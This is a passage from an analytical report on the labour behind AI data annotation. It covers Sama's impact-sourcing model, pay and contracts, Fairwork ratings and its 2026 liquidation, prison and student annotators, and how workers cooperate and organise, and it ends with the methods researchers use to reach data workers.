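None of the reported rulings decides whether the work caused the moderators' illnesses. In November 2026, The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was still calling for compensation and investigations (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*). By then Meta had moved its African moderation to Ghana, where The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) found even worse conditions. Compensation from Meta may depend on whether the courts ultimately treat it as the moderators' employer.

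## Data work as a route to better jobs

Sama, one of the companies that former moderators are suing in Kenya, started as a charity. Its founder believed that paid digital work would help poor people more than aid would, and the best case for data work as a route out of poverty still follows her reasoning. Annotation requires a computer, an internet connection and a short training course, so a company can offer a formal job to someone whom other employers would reject for lack of experience. Foreign clients pay for the work, so the wages do not depend on donors. The worker can support relatives, learn how an office runs and later apply for a better job with a reference.

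Data work is a route to better jobs only if it is better than what the worker would otherwise have been doing, teaches skills that other employers want, offers a real chance of promotion, and leaves people better off after the project ends. Each of these claims needs separate evidence. For example, a worker who doubles her income for a year and then goes back to casual labour has earned more for that year, but the job has not led to a better one.

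### Leila Janah and impact sourcing

Leila Janah founded Samasource as a non-profit in 2008 and worked with the Rockefeller Foundation to develop the idea of impact sourcing, which is outsourcing that deliberately hires poor or excluded people and presents this as a social benefit. Samasource became for-profit in 2019, with the original non-profit as a shareholder, and later shortened its name to Sama.

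Impact sourcing also suited the outsourcing market. As Muldoon, Cant and colleagues explain in *The poverty of ethical AI* (2023), impact-sourcing firms can take on short, irregular projects that ordinary outsourcing companies find unattractive. These projects are a poor basis for steady employment, however. The firms also still have to compete on cost and quality, which clients rank above social benefit.

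Sama selected entry-level workers by their previous earnings, employment history, access to education and neighbourhood. In early 2023 it reported that 70 per cent of the people it had hired this way in Nairobi had lived on less than $1.90 a day, and that 76 per cent had been unemployed or short of work. Suitable applicants could take a ten-day course in digital skills and annotation. They trained for five hours a day and received $5 a day for transport and meals.

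Some managers, however, preferred graduates because they learned the work faster. At Sama's centre in Gulu, in northern Uganda, almost everyone Muldoon and colleagues interviewed had a bachelor's degree, and one manager had not seen anyone without a degree hired in a year. Graduates in Gulu may well need jobs too, but they probably have more alternatives than the people Janah had in mind.

Sama counts its employees' dependants among the people it has helped. TechArena (2025) reports that the company had "impacted" 69,595 people through training and employment since 2008. Muldoon and colleagues break down the total for early 2023, when it was 65,343. Sama had employed 15,083 people, fewer than a quarter of the total, and given a short course to 9,312. Another 41,157 were employees' dependants. TechArena also mentions more than 11.3 million shillings in scholarships, roughly what two annotators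 would earn over 16 years at Sama's lowest Kenyan salary in 2025.

### Was the job better than the alternative?

Sama claimed that its workers earned 3.6 times as much on average after joining as they had before. That figure includes any increase they would have gained by finding work elsewhere. David Atkin and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology avoided this problem by running a randomised trial of Samasource's training and job programme in Nairobi from 2017 to 2020. They made offers at random, so the people with and without one were otherwise alike. Muldoon and colleagues report that people who received training and a job earned 40 per cent more on average over the three years than people who did not.

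A hypothetical worker who earned $50 a month before joining Sama would earn $180 if their pay rose to 3.6 times that level. If $180 were 40 per cent more than similar people earned without Sama, those people would earn about $129, so the job would have added $51 a month, not $130. The real figures cover different people and periods, so they do not fit together this neatly, but a 40 per cent gain is still large. That gain combines the effects of training and a job, so it cannot show whether the course would have helped on its own.

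In April and May 2023, Muldoon and colleagues studied what the jobs were like at two centres in Nairobi and the one in Gulu. They watched annotators at work and interviewed 46 workers and managers. Sama had invited them, arranged most of the interviews and provided the meeting rooms, so they also contacted current and former workers independently, including people who had lost moderation jobs and people whose contracts Sama had not renewed during attempts to form a union. Sama probably favoured contented workers when arranging interviews, and the independent group probably included more people with grievances.

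Sama's staff calculated that a living wage in Kenya in 2022 was 27,469 shillings ($201) a month. One annotator showed the researchers a payslip with a base salary of 23,805 shillings, 13 per cent less, and another said newcomers started on 20,000. The lowest-paid Ugandan interviewees also reported base salaries below Sama's living-wage figures for Uganda. A senior manager said everyone reached the living wage once the company counted bonuses and benefits, and partly blamed inflation for any shortfall.

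Workers with experience of other outsourcing companies nevertheless considered Sama one of the better employers. A senior manager estimated that its wages were 10 to 15 per cent above the sector's going rate. Some workers had paid off debts, bought small assets or gone back to studying, while others took out expensive loans to get through the month.

These findings are compatible with the trial, because a salary can be 40 per cent higher than workers could earn elsewhere and still fall below a living wage, which is based on what a household needs.

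### Contracts, the bench and unpaid hours

Sama's managers told the researchers that most employees might have yearly contracts. Most workers said theirs lasted one or three months, and some had one-week contracts. One worker interviewed on a Friday said they had no contract for the following week. When a project shrank, Sama put people "on the bench", where they waited without pay for another project, sometimes for months.

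Managers at Sama said that at any time the company might have 40,000 applicants, 2,000 people who had completed the course and 1,000 on the bench, meaning experienced workers waiting to come back. Sama employed between 2,000 and 4,000 people in East Africa, so there was one worker on the bench for every two to four employees. This made it easy for the company to accept a large project at short notice, and gave employees a strong reason not to complain.

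They worked from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., five days a week, with an hour of breaks each day. At those hours, the annotator with the payslip earned about 89 cents an hour. Workers who missed their targets might also have to stay late or come in for five or six hours on Saturday without pay. A five-hour shift every Saturday would lower the annotator's hourly pay to 80 cents.

Sama promoted itself as a good employer for women, who made up more than half of its entry-level workforce. Interviewees reported equal pay, but also serious abuses. Some said that managers put pregnant women on the bench shortly before they were due, which avoided three months of parental leave. One worker said this had happened to five to seven friends. Others said that male managers offered women jobs in return for sex, and that women put up with relationships with managers to protect their jobs. The researchers did not measure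 how common the abuse was, but workers at different centres described it.

### Skills and promotion

Employees could take online courses in subjects such as Excel, and some got help with writing CVs and preparing for interviews. Sama's announcement of its 2024 results, *Sama Achieves B Corp Recertification and Releases 2024 Impact Report* (National Law Review), also lists mentoring by senior leaders and training in AI skills.

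Several workers told Muldoon and colleagues that annotation itself had taught them nothing they could use outside the industry. Many thought the communication, presentation and office skills they had learned would be useful elsewhere, but they could find few other jobs. Sama had recently had little success placing staff in better-paid work, and it had not surveyed its former employees for some time. It therefore had little evidence for its claim that it helps workers move on to other employers.

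Janah wrote in 2017 that workers often stayed for only a little over a year. By 2023 managers wanted them to stay for three or four years and said that many stayed for more than five. Long stays can mean that the job is good, but at a company that promises to help people move on, they may equally mean that workers can't find other jobs. They are also weak evidence of job security, since someone on three-month contracts would sign 20 of them in five years.

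Muldoon and colleagues do not report how many annotators were promoted. The company said it preferred to promote its own staff, and the interviewees included quality analysts and team leaders, so annotators had at least one level to move up to. The same was true in the Indian firms where careers usually stopped soon afterwards. The best-paid jobs were in North America. Muldoon and colleagues cite an estimate from the job-review site Glassdoor that directors earned more than $300,000 a year, about 125 times an annotator's salary.

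### Fairwork's assessments in 2023 and 2025

The researchers did their fieldwork for Fairwork, which scores companies from 0 to 10. It awards up to two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, and gives a point only when it finds enough evidence. In August 2023, Sama appeared to meet none of the standards. *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023* (Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues, 2023) reports that the company then made 24 changes and that its score was 5 by December.

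The changes addressed many of the complaints. Sama agreed to raise base salaries to its living-wage figure from September 2023, which meant increases of up to 15 per cent for about 4,000 people. It started to phase out software that monitored workers' screens, and it let employees report a pregnancy to the company without going through their managers. It would also offer workers on long projects a contract for at least a year, or until the client's contract ended, except when it expected the project to shrink or end early.

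Fairwork (2025) followed up in 2024 and 2025. Sama took part again but did not allow site visits or a survey of its whole workforce, so Fairwork found 32 current and recent workers in Kenya and Uganda through unions, other contacts and a public appeal.

| | December 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 2 | 1 |
| Conditions | 2 | 1 |
| Contracts | 1 | 1 |
| Management | 0 | 0 |
| Representation | 0 | 0 |
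| Total out of 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Changes or commitments recorded | 24 | 22 |

The lower score does not prove that conditions had become worse. In 2023 the researchers gave credit for some promises, but in 2025 they counted only existing practices and promises that had led to real improvements, so a company that had changed nothing could have lost points. They could not confirm that Sama had kept seven of its 24 earlier commitments.

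Sama lost the living-wage point because its calculation left dependants out of the cost of food, usually a poor household's largest expense. Sama said it used the method named after the economists Richard and Martha Anker, which covers the needs of a worker and the worker's family. In August 2025 it raised its lowest Kenyan salary to 30,805 shillings ($238), 12 per cent more than its own living-wage figure for 2022. Sama had calculated that the living wage rose by 14.3 per cent in 2022 alone.

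Other problems had returned or persisted. Workers described spending unpaid time on corrections, meetings and wellness sessions, and Sama responded by changing its overtime policy to count these as paid work. It also introduced software that set daily targets from a team's average output, much as some of the Indian companies did.

The company had made contracts match the length of projects, which Fairwork considered a significant improvement, although workers' job security still depended on the client's project. But it had not kept its promise to make one-year contracts the default, and it still gave nobody a permanent contract, even after several years' service.

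### Redundancies and liquidation in 2026

Sama's 1,108 redundancies in April 2026 followed the end of its contract with Meta and affected about a third of its workforce in Kenya, based on the roughly 3,000 people it had there in 2025. WHIO reports that Sama had stopped content moderation in March 2023 but still labelled data for Meta. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that most of the people affected worked on the Meta project, which Sama had tried to persuade Meta to continue. Meta said the contract ended because Sama did not meet its standards.

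TIME broke the news of Sama's closure on 9 November. In *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, Perrigo (2026) reported that the company had written to its creditors to say it was closing and selling its assets. Sama blamed the lawsuits against it.

Sama hired poor people, paid more than most of its competitors and twice let outside researchers examine it. The older lawsuits concerned moderation work that it had stopped doing in 2023. Sama's defenders can argue that if those cases helped to destroy the company, they also helped to destroy jobs that had raised incomes in a randomised trial, while employers that never let researchers in could carry on. Some of Sama's workers may end up with those employers, or with no job at all.

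Critics can reply that the jobs were insecure well before the company failed, because Sama passed its clients' uncertainty on to its workers through short contracts and the bench. On this view, the lawsuits made Sama face costs that its moderators had previously borne. Ngugi reports that the Oversight Lab, the human rights organisation that was calling for compensation in November, objects that outsourcing leaves workers to pursue a contractor for redress while the company that benefits from their work avoids responsibility. Liquidation makes this worse, because anyone with a claim against Sama now has to compete with other creditors for whatever money is left.

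The order of events gives the critics some support. Sama lost the contract behind about a third of its Kenyan jobs seven months before news of its liquidation, and that loss would have seriously hurt the company even without legal bills. allAfrica's *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends* likewise treats the redundancies as a sign of how much Kenyan outsourcing depends on a few foreign clients. But the effects of the legal disputes and the lost contract may be hard to separate, since bad publicity and the investigation into the smart-glasses recordings could have influenced Meta's decision. Accounts showing both Sama's legal costs and its lost revenue would help settle the matter.

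Muldoon and colleagues argued in 2023 that competition pushes companies like Sama to limit their social benefits. Clients can move a contract to a cheaper country, and investors expect a return. They cite the investment firm Industry Ventures, which estimates that late-stage investors tend to aim for at least 20 per cent a year on their successful investments and hold a stake for six years on average, which means at least roughly tripling their money. Sama had raised $70 million in one funding round. Its managers said that two of the investors, a development fund and a pension fund, would accept lower profits and wait longer for them, so Sama may have faced less of this pressure than its rivals.

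Some of the better conditions at Sama existed because clients requested them. A client that wanted impact sourcing to provide lasting jobs could guarantee a minimum volume of work, or give workers enough notice to find other work. Without such a guarantee, Sama could offer a worker a higher income for a few years, which is a real benefit, but could not promise that the job would continue.

### Prisoners labelling text in Finland

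For a prisoner, the alternative to data work may be a different prison job or a day in a cell, so almost any tolerable task could count as an improvement. *Prisoners Training AI* (2022), by Tuukka Lehtiniemi and Minna Ruckenstein, examines a Finnish scheme in which prisoners labelled text for Vainu, a company that collects information about businesses. The Verge reported in 2019 that prisoners in Helsinki and Turku read articles to decide, for example, whether "apple" referred to the technology company. Vainu needed people who could read Finnish, and few Finnish readers do small tasks on international platforms.

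WIRED reported in 2023 that women in a prison in Hämeenlinna earned €1.54 an hour labelling text for Metroc, a company that tracks construction projects. Nobody could live on that pay outside prison, but someone in prison might reasonably prefer quiet work at a computer to the other jobs available there.

The scheme is much less convincing as preparation for a job. Companies use prisoners partly because hiring other Finnish speakers would cost far more, so a person leaving prison is unlikely to find the same work at an ordinary Finnish wage. Practice with computers and a regular working day could still help with other jobs. To find out, researchers would have to follow these prisoners after release and compare them with people who had done other prison work. The scheme may be worth running as a way for prisoners to spend their time, even if it doesn't lead to a career in technology.

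### State-backed centres and student interns in China

Governments in China promote annotation partly because it can bring office jobs to places that young people leave to find work, a prospect that also appealed to Janah. In 2019 Alibaba and a women's charity began a programme to train local women as annotators in Tongren, in the poor province of Guizhou. In 2024 the National Data Administration chose seven cities, including Datong and Baoding, as bases for the industry.

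For people with children or elderly parents, the alternative to a local centre may be a job in a distant city and long periods away from home. A centre could therefore improve their lives even if it paid less than a factory on the coast. But managers in the fieldwork by Wu and colleagues gave mothers simpler tasks, which could make promotion difficult, since someone who does only simple tasks has little chance to show that she could do more. Public support might keep a centre going for a while after it loses a client, but its workers then also depend on the government's priorities.

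Student interns have less choice. Rest of World's *China's AI boom depends on an army of exploited student interns* (2023) describes vocational schools that supply annotation centres with low-paid students. Vocational students generally need an internship to graduate, so they cannot easily turn down the placement their school arranges. For an accounting student, six months of drawing boxes around cars could be a loss compared with an internship in an accounts office, even though the same work would be a gain for an unemployed school-leaver.

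An internship can still start a career if the centre later hires its interns at full pay, but a centre that replaces each group with the next year's students is using the schools as a source of cheap labour. Employment records of where former interns work a year later would show which is happening.

### Graduates and professionals who train language models

Developers of language models also hire teachers, lawyers, programmers and scientists. A chemist, for instance, might write a problem that a model gets wrong, solve it step by step and list the points that a correct answer must include. The developer can use the list to grade the model's later attempts. Few people can do this well, so specialists ought to have more bargaining power than workers who sort photographs.

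The clearest sign of that power is a higher hourly rate, but unpaid tests and short projects can reduce effective hourly earnings, as they do for other data workers. Suppose a physicist gets $60 an hour but first spends six unpaid hours on tests and training. The physicist earns $37.50 per hour worked if the project ends after ten paid hours, and about $56.60 if it lasts for 100. Better terms would include pay for the tests, a guaranteed number of hours or notice before the project ends.

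Much of the evidence on specialists still comes from journalists' interviews with workers. The best-documented case is that of the GlobalLogic staff in the United States who worked on Google's AI products and lost their jobs in 2025. According to WIRED's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* (2025), GlobalLogic had recruited writers, teachers and other specialists, many with a master's or doctorate. Those it employed directly earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through other contractors earned $18 to $22 for the same work.

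Both groups earned more than the median of $15 an hour in the American survey of data workers, so their qualifications seem to have raised their pay. But people with the same expertise could earn about $10 an hour less because they had a different employer, and expertise did not protect more than 200 of these workers from losing their jobs without warning. The dispute over pay and conditions also suggests that the workers had less bargaining power than their qualifications would lead one to expect.

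A specialist's other options probably matter more than the specialism itself. A lawyer with a full-time job can train models in the evenings for good pay and stop if the terms get worse, much as the French teacher could ignore tasks that paid too little. A lawyer who has lost their job may have to accept the same terms for as long as they are offered.

The idea that data work leads to better jobs also doesn't fit workers who previously had better jobs very well. A writer who moves from a permanent post to short contracts may be better off than an unemployed writer, but she has not advanced in her profession. Her new work may also not last. According to documents seen by WIRED, GlobalLogic was using its specialists' ratings to train a system that could rate answers automatically, which would leave less work for human raters.

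## Cooperation and organising among workers

Mechanical Turk gave workers no way to talk to one another. It sent tasks to accounts and collected the answers, so requesters could easily imagine thousands of strangers working alone. Researchers who met the workers found many swapping tips, sharing accounts and teaching one another the job, but have found far fewer cases of workers organising to demand better terms.

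### Borrowed accounts and missed calls

In *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, Gray, Ali and colleagues (2016) studied four platforms, including Mechanical Turk and UHRS. They interviewed 118 workers in India between September 2013 and March 2015, and spent long periods with about 40 of them. Their evidence on American workers comes only from a survey and a short online task.

Joseph, a 22-year-old student in Kerala, could not open a Mechanical Turk account because his identity papers gave an old address. He bought an account from an agency, but it was soon suspended. He then found a man on Facebook who no longer used his own account and let Joseph work through it. The man deposited Amazon's paper cheques and passed on 80 per cent of the money, about $330 a month, keeping roughly $80. Joseph called him a "work friend", though 20 per cent is a lot to charge for lending an account and depositing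 cheques.

Fareed, who supported his family in Hyderabad through the platform, got help from friends in finding tasks. When a friend saw good work, he rang Fareed and hung up before the call connected, a free signal to hurry to his computer. Fareed also asked friends on Facebook whether a requester had approved their work, because they answered faster than requesters did. Another worker, Akbar, talked to a friend on the phone all night to stay awake. The two lived near each other but used separate internet connections because they feared that sharing one would get them suspended. Kauffman reports that Amazon's security checks could ban people who shared an internet address, even within a family.

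Workers helped each other less often with the tasks themselves. In the survey, only about 10 per cent said they would typically ask a forum, friend or relative when they did not understand the instructions. Even this much cooperation matters to requesters, because they often treat the most common answer as correct. If five friends discuss an image before labelling it, their agreement is little better evidence than one person's opinion. Gray and colleagues suggest that requesters state clearly when they need independent answers and let people work together openly on other tasks.

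### How many workers were connected

In April and May 2014, researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers 25 cents to mark their location on a map and say how they had found the task. Of 4,856 workers, 41.3 per cent had found it through an online forum and 36 per cent by searching the site. The task took less than a minute, so it paid well for the time, and workers recommend such tasks to one another. Forums probably brought fewer workers to ordinary tasks.

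Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016), in *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, tried to map all the connections between workers. In August and September 2015, they paid $1 for a task in which each worker chose a nickname, exchanged it with any workers they knew, and entered the nicknames they received. The 10,354 people who took part were probably close to the whole active workforce. Only 13.4 per cent were linked to anyone else, and half of those had just one or two links.

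The figure for reported contacts is probably too low, because workers earned nothing extra for reporting them. Still, using a forum did not necessarily mean knowing other workers. Although 59.1 per cent of workers used at least one forum, fewer than a fifth of these users had a reported link to another worker, by the study's figures. Many were presumably reading tips from strangers.

Workers in contact with other workers had slightly higher approval ratings and tended to find the researchers' task sooner. The study cannot show that these contacts were the reason, since experienced workers may make more contacts. If tips from contacts did help, they may also have hurt workers outside the network, because connected workers could take the best tasks before others saw them. According to Gray and colleagues, American forums often shut out Indian workers.

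### Why French workers had so little contact

The French platform workers whom Tubaro and colleagues studied in 2017–2019 had almost no contact with one another. In Venezuela, workers used private online groups to share guides to the tasks and find currency brokers.

The difference is probably mainly because the French workers needed less help. They used a local platform in their own language, and most had another job. They presumably did not need a broker to turn their pay into money they could spend. For a Venezuelan household that lived on platform income, a contact who knew an honest broker could be very helpful.

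Need alone does not explain why workers cooperate. Most American workers on Mechanical Turk had no trouble with language or currency, but they built large forums. Competition on a huge marketplace gave them a reason to share information about requesters, and there were enough of them to keep a forum busy at any hour. Workers outside the United States were only slightly more likely to have a reported contact with another worker (16 per cent, against 13.1 per cent of Americans). They mostly talked one to one, and more often about daily life, whereas Americans mostly used forums. A smaller French platform may have had too few regular workers for a forum to be useful.

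### Tricks and tips in Bangladesh

More recently, Rahman and Sultana (2025) described similar cooperation in *'Ghostcrafting AI'*. They spent eight months in Dhaka and Jashore between May 2024 and August 2025, watching classes at training centres and interviewing 34 people. Only 15 of them did data annotation, and many were designers or web developers on Upwork and Fiverr, so the study is better evidence about online freelancers in general than about data workers.

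Shamim, a 27-year-old in Dhaka, formed a WhatsApp group with others during a training course. When one of them could not fix an error, the others suggested solutions. Another worker did not know how to answer his first foreign client, so a more experienced friend rewrote his reply, and the client accepted his offer that day. Some advice was harmful, such as when people told newcomers to bid at rates too low to live on.

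Workers also taught one another to break the rules. On his trainer's advice, one worker under 18 opened an account with his older brother's identity card. Another used a friend's computer, telephone number and bank details in the United States to pass as an American, and earned far more than he could have with a Bangladeshi profile. Some hid a phone number in a picture of their work so that clients could pay them directly, avoiding the platform's 20 per cent fee, or $10 on a $50 job.

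Rahman and Sultana call all these practices "ghostcrafting", meaning the improvised skills hidden workers use to keep both their own livelihoods and AI systems going. The term highlights workers' skill, which "ghost work" can obscure, but it covers activities with very different effects.

If a platform suspends an annotator's account, she might cope by moving to another platform, get a friend's help writing an appeal, or quietly break the rules by using her cousin's account. She might also join 300 others in a collective demand that the platform give reasons for every suspension, which is the only one of these responses that could change the rule for workers they have never met.

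The researchers describe the worker's false American profile as a form of resistance. It helped him get around discrimination, but the clients who paid Bangladeshis less could go on doing so. He also had to keep quiet about his success, which would make it hard to use as an argument for equal pay. The study reports no organised campaign.

Workers who help each other can save a platform money. On Mechanical Turk, a worker called Raja spent long hours teaching his friend Anand and wrote out keyboard shortcuts that Anand taped to his wall, so Amazon gained a better worker without paying for the training. By contrast, LeadGenius, one of the firms in the Indian research, had a chat system and paid team leaders for time spent answering questions.

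### Turkopticon's reviews

Turkopticon began as a way for workers to help each other and later became a way to make collective demands. In Irani and Silberman's original browser add-on, workers scored requesters on communication, generosity of pay, promptness of payment and fairness. Other workers saw these scores as they browsed Amazon's list of tasks, so they could check whether a requester had refused to pay people before they started work.

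Reviews helped workers avoid bad requesters but could not make Amazon remove them. After ten years, Irani found that Amazon had done nothing about the causes of the complaints and was leaving volunteers to look after its workers. The volunteers were burning out. In 2019 she obtained a grant and invited all past and current contributors to a series of workshops. Forty workers took part. She had planned to hire an organiser, but the group decided to train workers as organisers instead. Workers from the United States, Britain and Venezuela joined the first committee, and only workers could vote on important decisions.

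The workers also wanted to run the software themselves. Two of them began learning to code, but it soon became clear that maintaining the system would take years of training. Volunteer programmers from the Tech Workers Coalition, a group of technology employees, took over the maintenance under the workers' direction.

### The campaign against mass rejections

The committee surveyed workers in 2020 to find a cause that most of them supported. Workers disagreed about a minimum rate of pay, and such arguments had split forums before. Nearly everyone objected to mass rejections, in which a requester refused to pay for a whole batch of work. Sherry Stanley, the first worker to become Turkopticon's lead organiser, once did about 80 simple tasks for a requester who rejected all of them.

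If requesters rejected 80 of a worker's 1,000 tasks, the worker's approval rating would fall to 92 per cent, too low for many requesters. The committee's 2021 petition asked Amazon to limit how many rejections could affect a rating, and suggested ten a day. Under that rule, the rating would have stayed at about 99 per cent if all 80 rejections came on one day. Requesters could still have rejected bad work.

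A few thousand people signed. Amazon corresponded and met with the committee over three years but changed nothing. In 2022 a requester called AI Insights rejected all 70,000 of its one-cent tasks. The unpaid wages came to about $700, so the damage to workers' ratings was probably much more serious. Six months later, Amazon admitted that the rejections were wrong but refused to compensate anyone. Krista Pawloski, another organiser, recalled that the committee brought a worker whose rating had fallen too low for her to carry on to its last meeting with Amazon. Amazon's staff agreed that such rejections were unfair but said they could not remove them from workers' records.

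Turkopticon had more success with individual cases. Pawloski, writing for the magazine In These Times in 2026, reports in *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race* that it helped more than 1,000 workers with mistaken suspensions over the past few years. It could also show that a problem was widespread when each worker might otherwise have assumed they were at fault. Computer Weekly reports that after a wave of suspensions one August, an online form drew about 150 reports within days and 305 by the end of the first week of September.

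When Mechanical Turk closed in September 2026, Turkopticon had more than half a million reviews of the platform's requesters. Many requesters had used false names, so the reviews will be hard to match to clients elsewhere. The experience and contacts of Turkopticon's organisers are more useful. In 2024 they decided to support data workers on every platform, and a worker on Prolific can still use their advice on fighting a suspension.

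### Two organisations in Kenya

Kenya's Data Labellers Association began as a group of ten workers formed at the end of 2023. One of them, Ephantus Kanyugi, told Arets in *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* that he earned $10 to $20 an hour on Remotasks when he joined in 2020, but later worked three hours for $2. The group wanted to register a trade union but found this difficult under Kenyan conditions, so it founded an association in early 2025 instead.

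Within a few months the association had 800 members. The founders had all worked as trainers and still had contact details for thousands of people they had taught, so they could reach workers who had never met each other. Most members keep their membership secret because they fear platforms will punish them. Secrecy protects their income but makes it harder for the association to show an employer how many of its workers have joined.

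Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that the association wants better pay and benefits, mental-health care, and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to annotate pornography for eight hours a day and then exchange sexual messages with people while posing as a chatbot. The association has also been working with government ministries and a human rights organisation to draft a code of conduct for employers. Kanyugi said in 2025 that CloudFactory, where he once worked, was willing to offer longer contracts, better pay and travel expenses, but his statement does not show that workers have received any of these.

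The African Content Moderators Union grew out of the disputes over moderation in Nairobi. TIME reported that more than 150 people who had worked for contractors to Facebook, TikTok and OpenAI voted on 1 May 2023 to set it up. The union wants recognition of moderators' skill and an end to unpaid overtime and undisclosed bonus targets. Its members' research into contracts and contractors helps other workers identify who is responsible for their conditions, but does not secure an agreement on pay. Sama's liquidation has removed one of the main employers with which the union might have negotiated one.

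### Why organising is difficult

Data workers on piece rates lose money whenever they stop working to attend a meeting, and they may have no shared workplace. An office gives workers a place to meet, but it also lets managers see who is talking to whom, and organisers can lose their jobs, as Daniel Motaung did at Sama.

Clients can be hard to find. After the AI Insights rejections, an Amazon representative asked Turkopticon's organisers whether they knew what name the company was now using. Complaining can also be risky. After one worker posted bad reviews of a requester, apparently an academic, and wrote to the ethics board overseeing the research, the requester found out her real name and threatened to report her to the authorities for harassment.

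American law also hinders organising because it treats independent contractors as businesses, so those who agree on a common price may be accused of price-fixing. Employees can bargain together without this risk, but their employer's client may end the contract, as Google did a year after Appen's workers won a rise, or move the work to another country, as Meta did with its African moderation. Whatever the companies' reasons, workers who know this history may hesitate to ask for more. Organising across borders would help only if workers in the next country refused worse terms, and many of them badly need the jobs.

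### Do studies exaggerate resistance?

Some studies make cooperation look stronger than it was. Gray and colleagues found some of their interviewees through forums and other workers' recommendations, which favours people with contacts. Their claim that the crowd is a network fits the Indian interviews better than it fits the later map, on which nearly 87 per cent of workers had no reported link. Calling every trick a form of resistance also exaggerates, because a hidden phone number may save a worker $10 without putting any pressure on the platform.

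Research that stresses workers' dependence can understate how much they cooperate and organise. Posada's account of platform extractivism explains well why Venezuelans accepted pay cuts, but it could leave readers thinking that they only endured them, when the same workers also found brokers, shared guides and got round quotas. Organising is also easy to miss when workers hide it, as most members of the Data Labellers Association do. Irani leaves some of Turkopticon's activities out of her history so that companies cannot use the history against the organisers.

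There is much stronger evidence that workers help each other than that they can change a company's rules. Turkopticon is the best-documented attempt to change such rules. Irani co-founded it and had reason to present it favourably, but she reports that its campaigns did not achieve their demands. Its organisers got many suspended workers back into their accounts, but Amazon kept the rejection rule until it closed the platform.

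## How researchers reach data workers and what they can infer

Nobody has a full list of data workers, so researchers cannot draw a random sample, in which everyone has a known chance of selection. How they find workers therefore affects what they can conclude. Recruiting through forums, as Gray and colleagues partly did, favours well-connected workers, and other methods have their own biases.

### Posting the study as a paid task

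The quickest way to reach platform workers is to post the study as a paid task. For *Data Work in Egypt*, researchers collected 292 complete questionnaires from Clickworker users in the second half of August 2024.

This method favours people who are often online. Suppose a platform has 1,000 workers, of whom 200 log on every day and 800 once a week. A survey open for one day would be visible to all 200 daily workers and about 114 of the others. Daily workers would make up 64 per cent of those who could answer but only 20 per cent of the workforce, so the results would exaggerate how many people depend on the platform. Keeping the task open for longer reduces the problem. The Egyptian survey ran for almost four months on Microworkers. But it had 133 questions, and about a third of the people who started it on the two platforms did not finish.

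Some workers take surveys often, while others rarely do. To reach both groups on Mechanical Turk in 2013–2014, Gray and colleagues also put a link to their survey inside ordinary tasks. For example, a worker who had sorted ten emails could then take the survey for a bonus. The researchers could not do this on UHRS, because outside vendors manage its workforce. On two smaller platforms, they relied on the owners to send out the invitation.

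Requesters' usual filters narrow the sample further. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), which includes interviews with people who label misogynistic tweets, admitted only Mechanical Turk workers in the United States with more than 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rating above 95 per cent. A survey of workers' software tools in the *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021) required 10,000 tasks and a rating of 98 per cent. At a minute each, 10,000 tasks take about 167 hours. The researchers said they wanted experienced workers. The same filter would make a study of unfair rejections unreliable, because it would exclude the workers whose ratings had suffered most.

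### Groups, referrals and agencies

Miceli and Posada recruited workers without help from the platforms they studied in Venezuela in 2020–2021. They asked the moderators of popular workers' groups on Facebook and Discord for permission to post a call for participants, then asked those who replied to suggest others, a practice known as snowball sampling.

Workers' groups can include people whom a platform has expelled. Juan, an interviewee, had lost his Workerhub account and the money in it without an explanation, so researchers could not have reached him by posting a task there. But people tend to refer others like themselves, and Miceli and Posada acknowledge that their participants may come from similar social circles. They compared their results with earlier studies and with the staff of the Argentine company. This could show whether workers elsewhere had the same problems, but it could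 not cover Venezuelans who worked alone and never joined a group. The gap matters most for findings about mutual help, since people in workers' groups often help each other.

Employees of annotation companies are harder to find because they do not get their tasks through websites where researchers can advertise. For *Whose AI Dream?*, Ding Wang and her co-authors paid a recruitment agency to find annotators in India. They wanted a range of specialisms but mostly got people who labelled images for self-driving cars.

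All 25 annotators had degrees in engineering or technology, so the researchers checked whether the agency had just picked graduates. The annotators said their employers required a degree, and managers in other countries described similar hiring. This is a good explanation for these 25 people, but the requirement may not apply across the industry. One manager said the minimum was a high-school diploma, and the interviews were in English, which would favour graduates whatever the employers required.

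### Entering through a company

A researcher who wants to observe annotators in their office needs the company's permission, and the company can set conditions. At the firm in Buenos Aires, the researcher spent several months requesting a meeting with the managers, and at that meeting signed a non-disclosure agreement that mostly covered clients' identities and the details of their models. After that, the researcher could shadow workers and sit in on meetings with clients.

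In India, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues signed a legally binding confidentiality agreement with the headquarters of a company they call Data Futures. Senior managers helped choose the five projects the researchers followed. The company hoped to learn about best practices at its centres, and the researchers shared their findings with it after the analysis.

Both teams published criticism despite these agreements, though readers cannot know what the researchers had to leave out. The agreements also make the findings harder to check, because nobody outside the project can ask the client that wanted 60 to 70 mapping tasks an hour for its account, and another researcher cannot easily return to the same office. Names can be missing for other reasons. Miceli and Posada also used pseudonyms for the Venezuelan platforms, which had not given them access.

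Where a conversation takes place can also affect what workers say. At the Indian centres, the nine formal interviews were all with managers and senior team leads who had been there for at least five years. Annotators talked to Chandhiramowuli at their desks, over lunch and on the bus. Someone at a desk might reasonably worry that the team lead was listening. Chandhiramowuli had some advantages in gaining annotators' trust, since she came from the region, spoke the local languages, had done annotation herself and, like most of the staff, was a woman.

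### Training centres and doing the work oneself

In Bangladesh, Rahman and Sultana worked with six training centres and a rural development charity. Coordinators scheduled 18 observation sessions and introduced the researchers to the classes. Observing classes is a good way to see how people enter the trade, which surveys of established workers miss. But interviewees needed at least six months' experience of platform work, so the study left out anyone who took a course, found no clients and gave up within a few months. Seven of the 34 participants were also trainers, who have a reason to describe platform work as a good career.

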